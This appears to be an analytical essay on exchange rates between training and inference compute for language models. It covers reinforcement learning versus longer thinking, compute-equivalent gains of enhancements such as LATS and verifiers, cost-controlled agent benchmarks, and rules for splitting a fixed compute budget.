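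Reinforcement learning can also replace another form of inference, repeated sampling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training reduced the average number of strategies it used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems than the original in one attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On these tests, part of the training's benefit was to produce in one attempt what the original model could have found by repeated sampling with a good checker.

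The benefit also includes gains on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved. The share solved in one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

### Does more reinforcement learning replace more thinking?

OpenAI published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes with no numbers, and Ord reads each as covering about a factor of 100. As Epoch AI summarizes his argument, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the reinforcement-learning slope is about half the inference slope, Ord estimates that matching 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning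 compute. His comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 gave broadly similar results.

The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to rounding. The ratio of the two gains, 60 and 33 points, is 1.8, which gives a factor of about 4,300. If we measure accuracy in log-odds, which turn a standard S-curve into a straight line, the ratio is 2.02 and the factor is about 11,000. The charts suggest that reinforcement learning took roughly twice as many orders of magnitude, whether or not the true curves are straight.

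Ord estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning is worth 3.2 times the inference, or 0.5 OOM. This covers only the reinforcement-learning part of training compute, so it isn't yet an exchange rate for training as a whole. How much the same tenfold increase adds to total training compute depends on the share that reinforcement learning already takes up. The table starts from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's share of 3.75%.

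| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute | OOMs of inference that replace one OOM of total training |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 1.3× | 4.1 |
| 37.5% | 3.5× | 0.93 |
| 375% | 8.1× | 0.55 |

When reinforcement learning is a small part of training, adding more of it is an efficient way to improve a model, and getting the same improvement from inference takes a lot of compute. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of training, half an OOM of inference compute replaces a full OOM of training compute. Developers have been moving toward the lower rows of this table, where reinforcement learning is a larger share of training. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

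Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the data are too thin for strong conclusions, since they consist of a few points on axes without numbers. It also argues that better methods change the slope. Khatri and colleagues fit the score R after reinforcement-learning compute C with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness. At the midpoint, ten times the compute adds points at a rate of 0.58 · B · (A − R₀), so a developer can improve the slope by raising either B or A. One technical fix, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

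Epoch AI reads the best recipe in that study as having more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would cancel the two-to-one disadvantage that Ord describes, so 100 times the reinforcement learning would match 100 times the inference. But these experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3 did, so they show that the slope can change, but not what it is at the largest developers.

Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training that penalized thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Developers can therefore partly choose how much of the gain depends on longer answers.

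Epoch AI also objects that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for about the same score. This decline weakens Ord's case that the burden will last, but it does not change the exchange rate between training and inference at any one time.

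### Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute

The studies so far compare a reasoning model with its predecessor. Ruiloba Portilla's data cover many models with different amounts of training, and gave the rate of 1.16 OOMs of tokens per OOM of training on GPQA Diamond.

Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens over a whole run of GPQA Diamond, with 1.6 million for the models with less training and 111,300 for those with more. The test has 198 questions, so if the models answered each one once, they used about 8,100 and 560 tokens per answer. Answers of the first length are typical of reasoning models, and answers of the second are typical of ordinary models. The comparison is therefore probably between smaller models that had reasoning training and larger models that had little or none, which makes it hard to attribute the whole exchange to inference.

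Grouping the models by training compute adds further uncertainty. Each group spans half an OOM, so the real gap between the groups could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. That alone allows exchange rates between 0.8 and 2.3, measured in tokens.

Each point on the curves is also the average of the ten best runs in a range of token counts. The ten best of a hundred runs are much further above average than the ten best of twelve, so a group with more models will look better even if its typical model is no better. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores at a given token count rose from one half-year to the next, so the measured rate also depends on release dates. It is too low if the models with less training are newer, because they benefit from better methods, and too high if they are older.

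### Two models of the same age

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoid most of these problems. OpenAI released them on the same day, trained them with similar methods, and gave both the same three settings for reasoning effort. Epoch AI's estimates, which Ruiloba Portilla uses, put the larger model's training compute at 9 times the smaller one's, or 0.95 OOM. The models are closer in inference compute per token, since each token uses 5.1 billion parameters in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller.

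OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the scores below, which the models achieved without tools on AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The last column shows how far above low effort the smaller model must go to match the larger model at low effort, estimated by interpolating between effort settings.

| Test | 20b at low, medium, high | 120b at low, medium, high | Extra effort steps for 20b |
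|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1, 72.1, 91.7 | 50.4, 80.0, 92.5 | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 4.2, 7.0, 10.9 | 5.2, 8.6, 14.9 | 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 37.4, 53.2, 60.7 | 47.9, 52.6, 62.4 | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8, 66.0, 71.5 | 67.1, 73.1, 80.1 | 1.2 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 35.0, 47.3, 54.8 | 49.4, 62.0, 67.8 | 1.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.4, 84.0, 85.3 | 85.9, 88.0, 90.0 | More than 2 |
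| HealthBench (health conversations) | 40.4, 41.8, 42.5 | 53.0, 55.9, 57.6 | More than 2 |

Longer thinking replaces training easily in contest mathematics but hardly at all in health conversations. On HealthBench, raising the smaller model's effort by two steps added 2.1 points to its score, and it would need another ten steps at that pace to match the larger model's lowest score. A model can solve an equation by thinking longer, but it can't recover a fact it never learned. OpenAI says the smaller model lags on knowledge-related tasks such as GPQA because of its size.

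Calculating a rate in OOMs also requires knowing how much token use rises with each step, which OpenAI plots but does not list. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) found that the highest of GPT-5's four settings used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest, or 2.8 times as many per step. If token use rises at the same rate across the gpt-oss settings, the same-model rate is about 0.2 on AIME 2025 and 0.6 on GPQA Diamond. If each step instead multiplies token use by ten, the rates are 0.4 and 1.3. The larger-model rates are 0.16 lower in each case.

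The rate also changes with the target score. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two models at low and high effort and found that on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a later version of the customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. The simple model with parallel equal-performance lines assumes that both gain equally.

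More effort can lower the score, in which case the extra inference is worth a negative amount of training. On HealthBench's harder questions, gpt-oss-20b fell from 12.9 at medium effort to 10.8 at high. *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning about information supplied with the question, found that on factual material the same model gained 3.5 points from low to medium effort, then lost 1.6 from medium to high.

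When more effort helps, it helps mostly on hard questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), switching gpt-oss-20b from low to high effort raised its overall accuracy only from 82.5% to 86.3%. On the third of the questions that people found hardest, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2%. But the models don't stop thinking when it no longer helps. *Medmarks* (2026) found that both gpt-oss models wrote more tokens on medical questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

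### A small reasoning model or a larger ordinary one?

A developer who wants to avoid long answers can use a larger model that answers directly. To test this choice, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had a large Qwen3 model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other.

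On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, the 3B model trained to reason scored 55.4% and the 14B model trained to answer directly scored 53.6%. Reasoning answers on open-ended tasks were about seven times as long as direct answers, so the 3B model used about 1.5 times the inference FLOP of the 14B model. If both base models were pretrained on the same amount of text, the 14B model used 4.7 times the training compute. The same-model rate is then about 1.3 and the larger-model rate about 0.3.

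Reasoning was much less efficient on multiple-choice questions. In one test of programming knowledge, a 3B reasoning model needed ten times the inference compute to do about as well as a 7B direct model, which is a larger-model rate of 2.7. Boizard and colleagues conclude that direct models are usually the better use of compute, and that reasoning is competitive only on open-ended tasks and in models with about 7 billion parameters or more.

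However, their training costs appear to cover only fine-tuning. They report that a 7B direct model took 1.6 times less compute to train than a 1.5B reasoning model with a similar score, which could not be true if pretraining were included. The conclusion applies to someone choosing among base models that are already pretrained. A developer who has to pretrain the model would save far more compute by choosing the smaller one.

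### Recent models and much larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute extended the measurements to long tasks with tools. They gave leading models released between April 2025 and April 2026 budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, though the test had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points, or about 6 per tenfold increase. That gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it was not. On HealthBench's harder questions, more than 600 times the usual budget added only 0.3 points.

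They also compared newer models with older ones on six benchmarks. The newer models solved more tasks on all six and solved them more reliably on five, but used fewer tokens on already solvable tasks on only four. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that a single multiple would describe the improvement only if each generation did the same work for a fixed fraction of the cost. Newer models also reach some scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones at any level of spending, and for those scores no amount of longer thinking replaces the better model.

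## How can a compute-equivalent gain overstate an enhancement's value?

Epoch AI's tenfold gain for reasoning models leaves out running cost, and so do the gains published by Davidson and colleagues. The table lists both the gain and the running cost for six of their enhancements.

| Enhancement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Factual questions, mathematics | More than 20 | 1 |
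| Retrieving similar text from a database | Predicting text, best of four datasets | More than 43 | Under 1.1 |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | More than 26 | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | School mathematics and others | More than 9 | 10 |
| LATS, a search agent | HumanEval (programming) | More than 10 | About 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | GSM8K (school mathematics) | More than 26 | 200 |

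Toolformer and the verifier have similar gains, but the verifier multiplies inference compute by 200, while Toolformer leaves it unchanged, not counting any compute used by the tools themselves. Davidson and colleagues found typical gains of 5 to 30 and no increase in inference compute for most enhancements, so this problem affects a minority of them, including the last three in the table.

The multiples for those three are rough estimates. For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues found that the reasoning in the example prompts was up to ten times as long as the answers. LATS writes five programs in each of eight rounds and calls the model twice for each program, which makes 80 calls. The verifier's multiple of 200 corresponds to the model writing 100 solutions and a verifier of the same size reading them.

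A multiple also depends on the baseline. Training a verifier on human judgements of each solution step, instead of on final answers alone, has a gain of about 8 and a multiple of 1. But the baseline here already writes many solutions and scores them all. Someone whose model answers only once would have to do all of that sampling to get the benefit.

### The experiment behind the verifier's gain

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. The baseline was GPT-3, fine-tuned on 7,500 worked solutions and answering each test problem once. The paper extrapolated from several model sizes and estimated that a model trained and tested this way would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

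Their alternative has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the worked solutions for only two passes, because after more passes its answers become too alike.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict that label from the problem and the solution.
4. For each test problem, write 100 solutions and return the one the verifier scores highest.

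When trained on all the training problems, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size beat the 175-billion-parameter model answering once. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model used 26 times as much training compute as the smaller one. Training the verifier added only about 0.05% to the smaller model's training compute.

The verifier did not help when there were few training problems. The score rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. A verifier much smaller than the model writing the solutions still worked well. A very small one would reduce the multiple from 200 to nearly 100, probably with some loss of accuracy.

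### When would the larger model cost less?

Two simple tests can add running cost back into the comparison. Both are illustrations, not taken from a published source, and they depend on the assumptions given with them.

The first test compares total compute. Let the plain model's training compute be 1, and let x be the inference compute it would use over its lifetime, in the same units. An enhancement with inference multiple m brings the total to 1 + mx. A larger model that performs equally well takes g times the training compute, where g is the gain. If it uses s times as much compute per task as the plain model, its total is g + sx. The totals are equal when

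x = (g − 1) / (m − s)

This is the matching rule for FLOP-matched comparisons, solved for the amount of use. The enhancement takes less total compute than the larger model only when use is below the break-even x. If m is no greater than s, as with Toolformer, the enhancement takes less at any amount of use.

The test ignores fine-tuning costs and assumes nobody has trained the larger model yet. It also counts only benchmark performance, which favors the enhancement because a larger model would usually be better at other tasks too.

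The right value of s depends on where the extra training compute goes. If all of it goes into model size, s equals g. This was true of the GPT-3 and PaLM models, because all models within each family were trained on the same amount of data. Under compute-optimal training, model size grows as the square root of training compute, so s is √g.

| Enhancement | Gain g | Multiple m | Break-even x if s = g | Break-even x if s = √g |
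|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 9 | 10 | 8 | 1.1 |
| LATS | 10 | 80 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Verifier | 26 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The choice of s makes little difference for the verifier, because 26 and 5 are both small compared with 200. The verifier's break-even point of 0.14 corresponds to about 650 million problems, at about 200 tokens per solution. A popular service could handle more problems than that, but a research group would not.

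The choice matters a great deal for chain of thought. With s = g, the larger model uses nearly as much compute per task as the small model with chain of thought, so its savings take a long time to make up for its training compute. The figure of 8 is also very sensitive to the length of the reasoning, because it comes from dividing by 10 − 9. If the reasoning were nine times as long as the answer instead of ten, the larger model would never save compute overall, while the figure of 1.1 would only rise to 1.3.

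If the gains are lower bounds, so are these break-even points. Davidson and colleagues usually obtained a gain by finding a small enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one, so a plain model would need even more training to match the enhanced one. A higher g raises the break-even point because it increases g − 1 and, since s rises with g, reduces m − s. If the verifier's true gain were 40, its break-even point with s = g would be 0.24. This assumes that m is right and that nothing else has inflated the gain.

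The gain, corrected for the compute used to run the models, is the larger model's total divided by the enhanced model's total, or (g + sx) / (1 + mx). The table uses s = g.

| Lifetime inference x | Toolformer | Chain of thought | LATS | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

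The published gain is the one in the top row, which assumes that nobody uses the model. At x = 0.01, the verifier's gain is two thirds smaller. At x = 1, where the plain model would use as much compute for inference as for training, the small model with a verifier needs almost four times as much total compute as the larger model.

A larger model can even need fewer resources per task, which makes s less than 1. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025) describes coding tests in which moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 16.8% and cut the energy per question by 40%. Training the small model to reason raised accuracy by a similar 17.3% but increased the energy per question by 57%. In mathematics, training the small model to reason raised accuracy by 34.3%, while moving to the larger model raised it by only 4.8%, and neither changed the energy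 per question much.

### Does the gain beat plain sampling?

The second test is whether an enhancement does better than the simplest use of the same compute, which is to sample more answers. At an exchange rate of r, sampling m times as many answers gives a compute-equivalent gain of m^(1/r). The table uses r = 1.5, the rounded rate from AlphaCode, and also lists the rate at which sampling would equal the published gain.

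| Enhancement | Multiple | Gain from sampling at r = 1.5 | Published gain | Rate at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 10 | 4.6 | More than 9 | 1.05 |
| LATS | 80 | 19 | More than 10 | 1.9 |
| Verifier | 200 | 34 | More than 26 | 1.63 |

Only chain of thought clearly beats sampling. The published gains for LATS and the verifier give no evidence that they use compute better than sampling does, but those gains are lower bounds, so both methods may still beat it. At r = 2, all three would beat sampling.

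The test assumes that a rate from programming contests applies to other tasks. AlphaCode could filter its programs with example tests, which school mathematics problems don't have. Sampling would therefore probably replace less training on GSM8K than the table suggests, and the verifier makes up for the missing tests by choosing among the samples. Coming close to AlphaCode's rate without any tests is a better result than the comparison of 26 with 34 implies.

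Chain of thought's success is less certain than it looks, because the estimate of its gain comes from PaLM, whose largest model was undertrained. Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gain from models that Anthropic's researchers had tested, which were probably better balanced, and found a gain of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. With a gain of 2 and a multiple of 10, chain of thought does worse than sampling, and the larger model begins to take less compute at x = 0.12.

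Most of those seven benchmarks test knowledge or common sense, where working in steps helps less than it does in mathematics. On an eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems, the compute-equivalent gain could not be meaningfully estimated because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one without chain of thought. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score on these problems by more than ten points. So whether chain of thought is worth the extra inference compute depends mainly on the task.

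### When extra training barely helps

A gain can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the compute needed to run the enhancement. It becomes very large on tests where extra training barely raises scores. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on MATH against the logarithm of training compute. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text and voting over many answers had a combined gain of 1.2 million by that line. They found some of these estimates implausible and reported the figure of more than 2,000 instead.

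Their procedure also tends to produce high estimates. When they could estimate the gain on a benchmark from several pairs of models, they kept the highest estimate unless they had a specific reason to reject it. They also relied on papers whose authors may have chosen tests that suited their methods.

The largest gain in the survey, more than 3,900, belongs to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. That figure is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which the training was designed to increase. On many standard language tests, InstructGPT had no gain. Real training compute usually improves performance on a wide range of tasks, so a gain of 3,900 on one measure is worth much less than 3,900 times the training compute.

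Gains from different enhancements probably don't multiply when the enhancements are combined. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when several enhancements improve the same task, though they had too little data to measure the effect. But increases in inference compute often do multiply, so a model that writes ten times as much per answer and also samples 100 answers uses about 1,000 times the inference compute.

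### LATS against simple retries

LATS shows what can happen to a gain when someone checks it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted the kind of tree search that board-game programs use. On a programming task, the agent works as follows:

1. The model writes a few tests of its own for the task.
2. The search picks a program to improve, favoring those that have scored well and those it has rarely tried.
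3. The model writes five new versions, and the agent runs them on the tests. The share of tests passed becomes each version's score.
4. If none succeeds, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which goes into later prompts.
5. After at most eight rounds, the agent submits the program with the highest score.

GPT-3.5 solved 83.8% of the HumanEval tasks with LATS, more than the 80.1% that GPT-4 solved without it. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, so they put the compute-equivalent gain from LATS at more than 10.

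Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that LATS uses more compute. They compared it with plain sampling on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. A simple agent given 250 attempts answered 42% correctly, while LATS answered 63% with 50 rounds of five candidates, so its search seems to have improved on sampling. But the agents were told after each answer whether it was correct, and users would rarely have such feedback. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated a compute-equivalent gain of about 400 from LATS's best HotPotQA score. This gain is inflated because LATS had that feedback, while GPT-4 answered directly without it.

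Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran LATS and two other agents on HumanEval again and recorded what each cost. One of the others, Reflexion, has the model write notes on its failed attempts and try again. The other, LDB, examines a failing program as it runs. They compared these agents with three simple strategies that use the example tests supplied with each task:

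- Retry asks the model again, up to five attempts in all, until a program passes.
- Warming does the same but makes later attempts more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table gives averages over five runs, with the total cost of all 164 tasks.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 73.9% | $0.05 |
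| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent at less than half the cost. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. Retrying is cheap because it stops as soon as a program passes, so most tasks take only one attempt.

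LATS's gain of more than 10 also disappeared. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored nine points lower than plain GPT-4 and cost almost five times as much. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, the 6.5 points that LATS added to GPT-3.5 correspond to a gain of about 2.6. At r = 1.5, sampling would need only about four times the inference to achieve that gain, but LATS cost about 190 times as much as plain GPT-3.5. With a gain of 2.6, LATS breaks even at x = 0.02, even using the original multiple of 80.

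Newer model versions do not explain the difference. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with versions from June 2023, and GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 77.4%, against 86.5% for plain GPT-4. The team found that the LATS code had counted some wrong programs as correct, and that papers on agents sometimes reported agent scores above the best of the team's five runs and baseline scores below the worst.

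HumanEval is now an easy test, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks. But they object to crediting those techniques with improvements that simple retries could have produced. They would control for cost even in research that aims only to find better designs, because otherwise an agent can top a leaderboard just by calling the model more often.

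### Later evaluations that control for cost

Similar problems have appeared in systems where several copies of a model discuss a question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of such systems. The group beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons for which the study also reported a baseline that sampled several answers. In 53 of these, the group's advantage vanished against that baseline. Across the comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average.

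In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7%. The five answers were the ones the agents gave before the debate began, so the debate used more compute to reach a worse result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for the number of single answers that would use as many tokens as a debate:

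k = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r (in this formula only) is the answer's share of the tokens in a single prompt and answer. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 single answers. Half of those tokens come from agents reading each other's messages.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with groups of agents using the same number of reasoning tokens, across models from three families. The single agent consistently matched or beat the groups on questions that require combining several facts. When all the agents read the same prompt, discussion gives them no new information, though it might still help when each agent has information the others lack.

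In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the largest comparison of agents that use tools, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. The most expensive system offered the best accuracy for its cost on only one benchmark. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, although "high" effort for Anthropic's models meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens.

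Spending more did sometimes improve results. Agents built for a particular benchmark usually scored higher than a general-purpose agent using the same model, but they cost more in 20 of 24 comparisons. A buyer would have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the price.

A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold for programming agents, reaches about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. A system that automatically improved its own scaffold reached 71.9%, though the two results come from separate reports.

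*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model 2.7%. But one model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, the simplest scaffold. Researchers therefore have to measure token use, because they cannot infer it from a scaffold's complexity. Many still don't measure it, and *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) finds that work on coding agents concentrates almost entirely on accuracy.

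### When running cost hardly matters

For some purposes, the uncorrected gain is the right number. Davidson and colleagues point out that inference for a single use takes very little compute compared with training, so running cost matters mainly in large-scale deployment. Someone who wants to know whether a model can be made to do something at all may need only a few successes. In the first test, x would then be close to zero, and at zero the corrected gain equals the published gain.

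Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, while running LATS with GPT-4, the least cost-effective method in the HumanEval comparison, cost 82 cents per task. Someone trying to get a model to write one dangerous piece of code would not be deterred by that price, or by one a hundred times higher.

On rare and valuable tasks, even a large proportional increase in inference cost can be worth paying. On 500 of the hardest MATH questions, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models made far fewer errors than ordinary ones but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, a hundredfold increase adds about ten cents. If the extra spending prevents an error on one question in five, it is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about 50 cents. Many questions in medicine,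 law or engineering easily meet that condition, but most casual chatbot questions do not.

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available. Simpler alternatives matter in such tests even when cost is no concern, because the most elaborate enhancement is not always the best. On HumanEval, an evaluator who relied on LATS would have measured GPT-4 at 88.0%, although a few retries were enough to reach 92.0%.

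## How should a fixed budget be split between training and inference?

A developer who can predict how much people will use a model can plan its training compute and lifetime inference compute together before training begins. The best split between the two depends on their exchange rate.

### The allocation rule

Ege Erdil derived a rule for this division in a 2024 article for Epoch AI. Suppose a developer can give up β OOMs of training compute, add α OOMs of inference compute and keep the same performance. Let T be training compute, I total inference compute, and t how far the developer moves from training towards inference. Total compute is then

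total(t) = T · 10^(−βt) + I · 10^(αt)

If T and I are the best pair, moving a little in either direction cannot reduce the total, so the slope of the total at t = 0 must be zero. That slope is ln 10 · (αI − βT), so αI = βT. Training should therefore get α/(α + β) of the total and inference β/(α + β). The exchange rate r is α/β, so training compute should be r times inference compute.

Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. At r = 1, using ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed by 90%, so 10 units of each give the same performance and the total falls from 101 units to 20. The table shows the best split for this developer at four exchange rates, and how much more compute an even split would need.

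| Rate r | Training share | Best training and inference | Total | Extra compute with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 43% | 11.9 and 16.0 | 27.9 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 10 and 10 | 20 | None |
| 1.2 | 55% | 8.8 and 7.3 | 16.2 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 5.8 and 2.9 | 8.8 | 5.8% |

These must be larger-model rates, because the rule adds up the FLOP of models that may differ in size. AlphaCode's rate was 0.74 when measured this way, and the rate in Hex was about 1.2.

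A moderate error in the rate does little harm because, near the best split, reducing either training or inference compute requires a nearly equal increase in the other, so the total hardly changes. Training and inference compute should differ by more than a factor of ten only if r is below 0.1 or above 10. At r = 10, an even split would take 47% more compute than the best one. The rate matters more for predicting how much compute a given performance will take, since the lowest total in the table falls from 20 to 8.8 as r goes from 1 to 2.

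The rule also gives the right response to growing demand. Suppose a developer at r = 1 uses 1 unit of compute for training and 1 for inference, and the number of tasks grows a hundredfold. Inference would rise to 100 units if the developer changed nothing. The developer does best to train with ten times the compute and use a tenth as much inference on each task.

In *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, Epoch AI models output as proportional to I · T^r, where T is training compute and I is inference compute. For a fixed total T + I, output is greatest when T/I = r. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+r). At r = 1, output quadruples because the developer can run twice as many copies of a model that is also twice as efficient. The same ratio applies to dollars spent if the price per FLOP is constant for each kind of compute, since constant prices don't change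 the slope of an equal-performance curve on a log-log plot.

### When the rule fails

The rule can show whether a developer's current split is the best one as long as the exchange rate holds near that split. Moving from a bad split to a good one requires the rate to hold across the whole range between them. Overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal, can at most cut inference compute to a fifth in exchange for 16 times the training compute. A developer who starts with 1 unit of training and 10,000 of inference would end up with 16 and 2,000, and inference would still be 99% of the total. If its conclusion is wrong, Epoch AI thinks the most plausible reason is that developers run out of ways to save inference compute while inference still uses most of the compute.

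The rate may also be far from 1. Erdil cited Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 survey as evidence that it is close to 1, but later results vary more between tasks. The scores of the two gpt-oss models imply a larger-model rate below 0.3 on AIME 2025, so training should get less than a quarter of the compute for that task. On HealthBench, if the smaller model's slow gains from extra effort continued, the rate would be above 5 and training should get more than 80%. The best split for a general-purpose model, which has to handle both kinds of task, depends on what people use it for.

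Timing also complicates the choice, because developers pay for training before they know how many people will use the model and pay for inference later, when chips are cheaper. Falling chip prices favor inference, while uncertainty about usage can lead developers to spend too much or too little on training.

### Expected demand favors smaller models

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated how far a developer should take overtraining. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to the results of about 400 training runs:

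L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The usual approach fixes training compute and finds the N and D with the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and minimized lifetime compute, 6ND + 2N · D_inf, where D_inf is the number of input and output tokens the model will process for its users. This minimization has no closed-form solution, so they solved it numerically.

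If a developer wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects demand of 100 billion tokens, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much data. This takes 1% more training compute and 14% less inference compute. Shrinking the model slightly adds little training compute because the 7-billion-parameter model uses the minimum needed to reach its loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect.

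Higher demand justifies more overtraining. To match a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and serve 2 trillion tokens, a developer should train a 7-billion-parameter model on more data, which saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of total compute. These figures imply that the smaller model uses about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for training and 2.8 × 10²² for inference, so by Erdil's rule the exchange rate of overtraining at that point is the ratio of the two, about 2. At a demand of 10 trillion tokens, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data replaces a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and saves 28% of total compute. The implied exchange rate falls to about 1.3, so each further OOM of training saves less inference as a developer overtrains more.

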